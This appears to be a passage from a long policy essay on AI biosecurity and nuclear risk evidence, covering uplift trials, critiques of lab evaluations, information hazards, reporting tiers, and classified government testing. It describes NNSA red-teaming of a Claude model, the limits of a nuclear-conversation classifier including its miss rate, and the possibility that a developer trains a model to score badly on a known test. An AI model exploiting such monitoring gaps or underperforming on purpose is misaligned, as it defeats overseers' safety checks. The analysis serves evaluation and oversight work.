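The models in the trial are now well out of date. Much the same happens in medicine, where researchers have run many more trials of AI. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomized trial evaluated a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Randomized trials are the strongest kind of evidence, but they tend to test the oldest models because researchers need time to recruit and follow participants.

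No laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models appears to have come out by early November 2026. In the most important later work, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio and the research organization RAND reanalyzed the Active Site trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right materials from a list. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice, yet only 12 completed the task, so the hands-on work looked like the barrier. But according to the notebooks, many participants had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had combined materials and a method that could have worked.

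Among the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of 56 overall (21%). Much of the failure therefore came from choices that a better model could have corrected, and the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate the benefit of choosing correctly, because those people may also have been more careful in the lab. Another trial is needed to test whether better advice would produce more finished work. But the reanalysis weakens any argument that takes the 2025 result as proof of a lasting barrier.

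### What the developers' tests measure

Companies cannot run an eight-week trial for every model, so they mostly rely on written tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran any. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

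Ho and Berg mainly complained that a good score on such a benchmark is hard to interpret. A model that does badly probably adds little danger, but a model that does well may or may not add much. One common benchmark asked models to find errors that the test writers had put into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Models had also come close to the maximum score on most of the public benchmarks, so these could no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

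Outsiders could not assess many of the remaining tests. Anthropic, for instance, ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons, and described a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. The average score without AI was 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, which is possible only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range. They accepted that companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but doubted that the scoring range was one of them.

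The evaluations also barely addressed the physical obstacles that skeptics emphasize, such as the need for manual skill and laboratory access. Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had been largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model, because the company could not rule out the danger. One can accept all their criticism of the evidence and still favor the precaution. Someone who opposed it would have to argue that unnecessary safeguards have greater downsides than Ho and Berg assumed.

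Biology benchmarks are improving in some ways. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder ones still separates stronger models from weaker ones. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an older biology benchmark with more realistic tasks, in which models have to write their own answers and find information in files. Scores fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. Developers have also begun to acknowledge the problem. OpenAI introduced a new benchmark in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), and wrote that existing ones, built around images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

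### How far the experts disagree

Median estimates don't show how widely experts disagree. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Vaccaro and colleagues cited a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, that also found that experts disagreed widely about the size of the threat from AI in biology and what to do about it.

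Much of the dispute is about how far AI can replace tacit knowledge. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, expresses more confidence that it can than Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, which compares biology to plumbing or surgery. Experts can also disagree because they have different dangers in mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange supported his concern by citing AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and work better than the best natural ones. A trial with beginners provides almost no evidence about that danger, which would probably involve skilled scientists first.

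After Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's result and one another's forecasts, the range of estimates narrowed considerably. This is encouraging, but experts can agree and still be wrong, as American intelligence agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

### Would other people judge better?

This record would justify ending specialists' special role in estimating these risks only if somebody else would estimate them better, and the evidence that lay people would is poor. Experts may have been too slow to expect progress, but members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it to be slower still. In spring 2026 they predicted that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, against 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was three-hour tasks, a length that the METR result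 passed while the survey was still open. Neither of the biological surveys included a sample of the general public, so nobody knows how one would have done there.

The superforecasters are the best evidence for including people from outside the field. They predicted the trial better than the virologists did, and they were ten of the fifteen most accurate respondents. The other five were biosecurity experts. But the researchers had chosen the superforecasters for their past accuracy, so they were very unusual outsiders. Like the experts, they also misjudged when AI would match the virologists. And designing the trial required people who knew which laboratory tasks to test. A panel that combines forecasting skill with subject expertise looks better than a panel with either alone.

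Outsiders without a forecasting record can still find mistakes. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on an internet forum, pointed out a problem with a question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The institute had asked its panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios, "slow," "moderate" or "rapid," but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. If everyone is 60% confident in the moderate scenario, everyone might choose it, so its share could be 100%. The institute revised its report. Finding the error took careful reading but no knowledge of AI, much as Ho and Berg needed only arithmetic to notice the 125%. Outsiders can check experts' work this way only when the experts publish their questions and methods.

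Experts can also publish forecasts that others can score. Before a trial's result was known, Parry and colleagues recorded predictions and asked forecasters how different results would change their estimates of the risk, so that nobody could later reinterpret the trial to fit an existing view. A developer could do the same before testing a model by publishing the score it expects and what it would conclude from a higher one. Over time, this would show whose judgment deserves trust. It would not settle how great the danger is, because the fifteen forecasters who were most accurate about the trial had put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18%, only slightly different from the whole group's 0.3%.

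After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. In the first survey, they had said that their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

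## Which details are too dangerous to publish, and who decides?

Outsiders caught the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey because the institute had published its questions. People who study biological weapons deliberately withhold some of their work, because a good threat model shows where attempts usually fail and what would get past the obstacle, and an attacker could use that as easily as a defender. If specialists are right to withhold this information, the public cannot join any discussion that depends on it. Somebody has to decide which details are dangerous enough to withhold, and experts often disagree about that.

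### How true information can be dangerous

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea. For example, once the United States had shown in 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible, every other state knew that an effort to build one could succeed.

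An attention hazard is the danger of drawing attention to facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search through many possible methods for a good one, and experts who write paper after paper about one kind of attack shorten that search. Bostrom noted that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

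*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of public concern encouraging a weapons program without revealing technical details. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and it went on to develop them and use them in the Second World War. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological program. It is much harder to count the people who heard the same warnings but gave up after learning how difficult the work was.

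Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

How dangerous a fact is depends on who might use it. Only a large state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Lewis and colleagues drew a practical rule from this. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know the easily discovered facts, so publishing those facts mostly helps defenders. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, they may be unable to discover even these facts themselves, so publishing them removes an obstacle. AI companies'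 threat models are largely about beginners, so by this rule the companies should be cautious even about facts that any virologist could find.

### Three disputes in biology

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the paper raised the possibility that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus.

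The Australian government judged that publishing the paper was safer than withholding it, partly because another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realizing what it would do. Critics replied that the information could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution thought anyone could have predicted the result, so the researchers should never have attempted the work. Other experts credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, since it had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

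The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. H5N1 rarely infects people, but 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and 2018 died. A biosecurity board that advises the US government recommended against publishing the two papers. A moratorium on such research followed. It later mostly ended, with new policies for vetting proposals before they receive funding.

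Opponents of publication feared that the sequences of the altered viruses would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggested counting nature as one of the adversaries, because secrecy would "help" the natural virus by hiding information needed to monitor it, just as publication would help a terrorist. Fouchier had already announced his result by the time the advisory board took up the question. Lewis and colleagues warned that such late attempts at secrecy draw attention to the finding and reveal to bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous.

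In the third case, secrecy made it harder to discover that a danger was smaller than it seemed. In 2013 researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and that existing antitoxins did not work against it. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment, which greatly reduced the number of laboratories able to work on one. When other laboratories received the bacterium that produced the toxin, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

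Lewis and colleagues thought the case for publishing had to be stronger for mousepox than for the toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization, while the worst plausible use of the toxin was a new weapon of terror. They also compared dangerous projects to puzzles. The more pieces are still missing, the less harm it does to reveal one, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal. In a threat model, that piece is whatever gets an attacker past the stage where most attempts fail.

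Specialists are well placed to say which piece is hardest for an attacker, but in the mousepox and H5N1 disputes, experts who understood the biology still disagreed about publication. They differed over how likely an attack was and how much delay to medical progress was acceptable to prevent one.

### Why individual discretion leaks

When each scientist decides alone whether to publish, dangerous details tend to get published, even if nearly everyone is careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

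Suppose that n people know a dangerous result, and that each would publish it with probability p. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so

chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If twenty people each independently have a 5% chance of publishing, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The chance of publication is about 23% with five people and about 92% with fifty.

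Someone in a group may publish harmful details even if nobody in it is selfish or reckless. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants the best for the world, but each person's estimate of the value of publishing includes a random error. If publishing would do harm, the person who publishes is the one who overestimates its value the most. When the harm is as large as the typical error, the chance that someone in a group of four publishes is about one in two.

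Their historical examples include the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy left policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny. They pieced the mechanism together and published it.

The formula probably overstates the danger in a small profession. Scientists who trained together and read the same journals make many of the same mistakes, so their decisions are not independent. If all twenty always made the same decision, the chance of publication would be 5%, the same as for one person. But a secret that spreads to other countries and professions reaches people whose judgments differ more.

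Bostrom and colleagues proposed remedies that all require people to act less on their own judgment. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, although sharing it may itself be the hazard. They can demand stronger evidence from themselves as the group grows, hold a majority vote, or defer to an institution such as the law. After two controversial papers in the early 2000s, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for information that someone might easily misuse.

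Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that even a rule letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because it would leave one decision-maker instead of many. They did not recommend this rule, but it shows that the unilateralist's curse comes from the number of people who can act alone. The curse is a reason to decide together, but not to prefer experts to anyone else. Bostrom and colleagues left open whether a vote should include only those able to act or everyone the decision would affect.

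The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose twenty reviewers check a safety report, any of them can strike out a passage, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly striking out a harmless one. By the same formula, a harmless passage has a 64% chance of being removed. A company that wants to avoid leaks without hiding too much therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, as well as careful reviewers.

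Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly favor their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people may remember the mavericks whose actions turned out well and forget the others, and that scholars of past ages may have been so deferential that some extra boldness did good.

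Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agreed with the theory but thought that ordinary institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist with a promising but possibly harmful drug can safely pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch any harm. He wrote that the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. He also criticized flu researchers for relying on internal review and colleagues with similar priorities to assess their own experiments. The same criticism applies to any specialists who judge the danger of their own field.

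### Three tiers for biological tests of AI

AI companies are in a similar position when they test models for biological dangers. If each company decides alone what to publish, the least cautious one determines what attackers can learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, proposed a shared rule in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the contents of a test report by who should see them.

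| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, the general method, who took part, which models the researchers tested, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques for getting better performance from a model |
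| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of training data, and private datasets |

Information moves to a tier with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard. For instance, a public report on a benchmark should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Researchers should also publish the scores of people who took the same test, because readers need those scores to interpret the model's, and publishing them is unlikely to help an attacker.

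Full threat models are shared with trusted networks because an attacker could use them as a guide. The invented example of attackers who mostly fail at the laboratory stage is harmless because it names no virus or technique. If it included the virus, the step where beginners go wrong and the advice that would correct them, an attacker would know where to concentrate his effort. The Frontier Model Forum added that even trusted contacts should see little of the fully specified models for the most serious threats.

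Some details can move between tiers depending on the test result. For example, researchers should normally name the model they tested, but not if the test reveals an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the danger. Details of a weakness stay private until the developer has fixed it or a set period, such as twelve months, has passed. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

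The Forum reported that some experts want more openness in every category when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a developer has looked for the ability and not found it, so its report is likely to contain less that could help an attacker. Outsiders also have good reason to check the claim, because it may support a decision to release the model.

Such a claim is hard to check under the tiers, however. A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough, as AISI found when it raised a model's score by improving its tools. To judge the claim, outsiders therefore need to know what the testers tried. The tiers restrict most of that information to trusted networks because it might also help people misuse the model. The Forum acknowledged that many experts wanted it made public, but there was too little agreement to put it in the public tier. As a compromise,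 it suggested that developers might publish how many hours they had spent improving a model's performance. This would expose a careless test, but it could not show that a long one had used the right methods.

### Who sets the limits, and who can question them

The Forum based its tiers on expert discussions it had held, and described the tiers as the preliminary thinking of its member firms. Those firms have an interest in which details are withheld. The Forum's reasons for withholding training data, for example, include proprietary concerns as well as misuse, so a reader who finds a gap in a report cannot tell which reason explains it.

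Writers on secrecy have long been suspicious of such arrangements. Bostrom, though he took information hazards seriously, observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote of government secrets that "for many insiders access to classified information is the chief source of their power." Bostrom sketched one possible response in which outsiders help decide which knowledge to pursue, since scholars are likely to be biased in favor of their own fields. He also sketched the opposite, a firm commitment to free inquiry, and did not choose between them.

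The tiers still give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. Ho and Berg had no such standard to cite when they complained about the scoring range missing from Anthropic's planning trial. Under the public tier, developers should explain how they calculated their results in enough detail for readers to assess them critically, which seems to include giving the scoring range. A critic can now point out that a company has fallen short of its industry's standard, without having to argue from scratch that the detail is harmless.

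Experts disagree about which details are too dangerous to publish, so leaving the decision to them does not settle the question. 80,000 Hours' *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?* presents anonymous answers from eleven specialists, all at least mid-career. One thought that biosecurity should never become a popular movement and wanted public disclosure only where it was absolutely necessary. Another thought that frightening stories inspire attackers more than facts do, because an honest account of the cost, the delays and the chance of getting caught makes an attack look like a bad idea.

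That second specialist also described a case in which secrecy weakens a defense. Companies that make DNA to order have to check whether a customer's sequence is dangerous, but governments give them only some of the sequences they consider dangerous, so the companies may not recognize a dangerous order.

Another specialist complained that a small number of people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence over biosecurity. The specialist thought these people didn't deserve that influence, because they made too many mistakes in areas where the specialist could check their reasoning. The specialist also suspected that their threat models contained severe mistakes that outsiders could not find. Eleven interviews, which 80,000 Hours did not present as a survey, cannot show how common these opinions are. But even among the experienced people interviewed, those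 who accept that the danger is real disagree about whether the field is too secretive or too open.

Secrecy causes the most trouble for newcomers. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a forum post about biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement, describes junior researchers who defer to senior ones because they cannot see the reasoning they would need to criticize. Many of them settle on a short list of approved projects. The post was written by someone who had joined one of these, a project to stockpile protective equipment. Respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and last around five years. Advocates who want governments to spend that much have to explain which disasters would justify it, but they feel unable to give the details.

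Some replies to the post make the problem look more manageable. One commenter wrote that people can justify most policies against extreme biological risks by pointing to natural pandemics or laboratory accidents, which they can discuss freely. This works for basic equipment, but less well for measures that make sense only against a deliberate attack. A person who ran a biosecurity grant program replied that much of the field's secrecy came from the time needed to write things up, relationships with donors and concern about public relations, rather than from dangerous information. People in the field could reduce that part of the secrecy without making an attack easier.

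The post proposes a written guide, a hotline for people unsure what they may say, and a moderated online forum for vetted members. Each would let more people criticize a threat model without publishing it. The reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial by Rodriguez and colleagues required the participants' notebooks, which suggests how valuable this kind of access can be.

### Redaction in law

California has addressed part of this problem by law. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, which it defines by numbers of casualties and amounts of damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

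Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers should then be able to see whether a company is invoking public safety or a trade secret, and an investigator could later compare the two versions. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer makes the first decision about what to remove, and a reader who doubts that a cut was necessary cannot see the missing text.

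Californian legislators also chose to keep some information from the public entirely. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The state now learns about risks that its residents may not, and residents have to trust officials to understand the summaries. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report on serious safety incidents, with the details anonymized and combined.

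The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information a model gives out if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This makes sense for specific data, since a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little. But the exclusion also rules out most attention hazards, because these arise when someone singles out facts that are already public. Whether it would cover a model that picked the most promising method from hundreds of published papers would depend on how a court read "substantially similar form."

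The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The transparency chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models and, like the Forum's tiers, distinguishes between audiences. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must give their current documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and must give businesses that build on their models the documentation they need within 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. The code only recommends releasing the documentation to the public. Under this chapter, an ordinary reader may see less than a regulator or a corporate customer, whether or not the material is dangerous.

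### Which tasks need secrecy

Listing possible harms needs little secrecy. The Californian law publicly lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and companies list much the same dangers in their frameworks. The exception is an unfamiliar and very specific danger, because the idea alone may help an attacker. Someone who thinks of one should tell people who can act on it before writing about it publicly.

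Secrecy restricts threat modeling far more than any other task, especially in biology, where the most useful parts of a threat model are also the most dangerous to publish. Even there, the restriction covers particular steps, techniques and weaknesses, but not the model's general structure, its assumption that the attacker is a beginner, or whether anyone has tested the result in a laboratory.

An estimate of a hazard's likelihood can usually be published even when the evidence for it has to stay private. Parry and colleagues, for example, published forecasters' probabilities of a deadly outbreak without explaining how to cause one. Readers who see only the number have to trust the people who produced it, and that trust is easier to justify when those people let critics from outside their organization examine the hidden evidence.

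People can decide how much risk to accept without knowing how to make a virus, but they need an estimate of the danger. Secrecy can therefore affect the decision by hiding a mistake in the threat model. In the botulinum toxin case, the journal accepted a restriction on the claim that no antitoxin could stop the toxin, and the laboratories that might have corrected that claim did not have the sequence.

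## What does classified evidence add, and how can it be checked?

According to the specialist reply, some of the evidence about catastrophic hazards is classified, so only people with a security clearance can take it into account. Sharing classified evidence can be a crime, whereas the researchers who withheld the botulinum toxin's sequence did so by agreement with a journal and could have changed their minds.

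### What only governments hold

The clearest example is the design of nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which under the revised act of 1954 covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law applies from the moment someone works it out, even if that person never had access to a government file. In 1979 the US government used the law to obtain a court order stopping *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case only after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information.

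An AI company has trouble testing its own models for nuclear dangers because a tester must know how warheads are built to tell whether an answer about one is right, and a private company has no right to that information. A virologist, by contrast, can check a chatbot's answer against published research or her own laboratory experience.

Governments also hold intelligence about who is trying to do harm. This can help estimate the number of attempts a year, the term in a threat model that laboratory tests cannot measure. An intercepted message might show that a group is looking for a pathogen, and a seized notebook might show which step the group failed to complete. A company with this information could test its models on that step.

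Intelligence agencies watch states and known groups more closely than individuals. Aum Shinrikyo had a large membership, considerable wealth and a chemical weapons factory, yet a US Senate investigation after its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway found that American agencies had paid the cult little attention. A beginner working alone, who appears in most AI companies' threat models, is even harder to detect in advance, so secret intelligence probably adds least to these models, which the companies rely on most.

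### Testing Claude for nuclear dangers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. In April 2024, NNSA staff began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get harmful answers out of it as an attacker would. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the testers worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used in one before. The company kept the findings confidential but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

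The public learned that the tests had taken place, but not whether Claude had said anything dangerous. Outsiders could examine more of the next stage. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

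Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic wrote that this was harder than the technical work. They therefore used invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA then checked whether the labels were right, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

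Anthropic reported that, in a test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. When the company announced the tool in August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described its purpose as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

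Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations. It wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, later identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

The NNSA put part of what it knew into a list that people without access to weapons secrets could use, which supports the view that classified knowledge need not shut everyone else out. A spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* that other companies could easily do the same. But any warning sign too secret for the list could not go directly into the classifier either, and nobody outside the NNSA can tell how much the agency left out.

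### What outsiders can work out

Readers without a clearance can still learn a good deal from the published figures. Suppose that a share h of the test prompts were about weapons. The classifier labeled 94.8% of these correctly, and it labeled all the others correctly, so

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

This gives h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%, so only about 27% of the prompts were benign. FedScoop reported more than 300 prompts. If the test used 300, about 80 were benign and about 220 concerned weapons, and the classifier missed about 11 of the weapons prompts.

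Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the test cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. Even if half of the 300 prompts had been benign and none of those had been flagged, the limit would have been about 2%.

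A small difference in the false alarm rate has large effects because very few people who ask about nuclear topics want a bomb. In an invented example, the classifier reads 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics, 20 of them from people seeking a weapon, and catches about 19 of the 20. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 100 harmless conversations, which a small team could read in a few days. With a rate of 3.7%, it would flag about 3,700. Both rates are consistent with a perfect score on 80 prompts, which is why the second review matters. Anthropic's experience with news from the Middle East had already shown that the true rate was above zero.

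Arithmetic cannot show whether the prompts resembled what a real weapons program would ask. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, so the classifier could score well and still miss an approach the examples did not suggest. Only someone who knows how states have tried to build weapons and disguised their questions could judge how realistic the prompts were. The premise about classified evidence is therefore largely correct for nuclear weapons, but it applies to the test's content and not its statistics.

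### A secret threshold for hacking ability

In 2026 the US government moved more of its AI testing into classified settings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for dangers to national security. In May it announced agreements with three more developers that provided for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would run the tests in classified environments. The office had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted that developers supply versions with weakened safeguards for testing.

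A presidential order in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), went further by giving several agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models cross it. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

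Intelligence officials use a secret test to decide which models count as dangerous, which puts the specialist reply into practice. The consequences for a company are mild. The government asks developers of covered models for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, but companies can refuse, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected to the secrecy anyway. He wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

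The NSA has decent reasons to keep such a test secret. It probably knows of software flaws and foreign hacking methods that nobody has published, and releasing a test based on them would reveal them. A developer who knew the tasks could also train a model to do badly on them. But these reasons don't apply to a general description of the threshold. Britain's AISI publishes how well models do on its graded hacking tasks without giving attackers anything useful. The NSA could similarly say whether its threshold is a model that finds flaws in software or one that can break into a defended network without help.

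The government also has less of a monopoly on knowledge here than in nuclear weapons, because many of the best hackers work for private companies and universities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticized the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, no outside expert is in a position to catch it.

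Meanwhile, CAISI stopped publishing its results. It had reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so the reports helped businesses decide what to avoid. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

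The office was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then it had a new name and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article compared this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

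Outsiders have learned a little by other means. The White House said in August that it had finished the framework (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said he wanted access to all AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued for it. The government released 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly".

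### The aluminum tubes

A well-known example of analysts misreading secret evidence is the American assessment of Iraq's nuclear program. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets, which Iraq already made from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

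In October 2002 the intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate for Congress. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and cited the tubes as a main piece of evidence. The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for other reasons but disagreed about the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about both the program and the tubes. The dissenters on the tubes included the government's leading centrifuge experts, but the majority view prevailed.

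The government also released a public version, which said that most intelligence specialists believed the tubes were for centrifuges and that some did not. It did not identify the dissenters, so an ordinary reader would have assumed that the people who knew most about centrifuges were in the majority.

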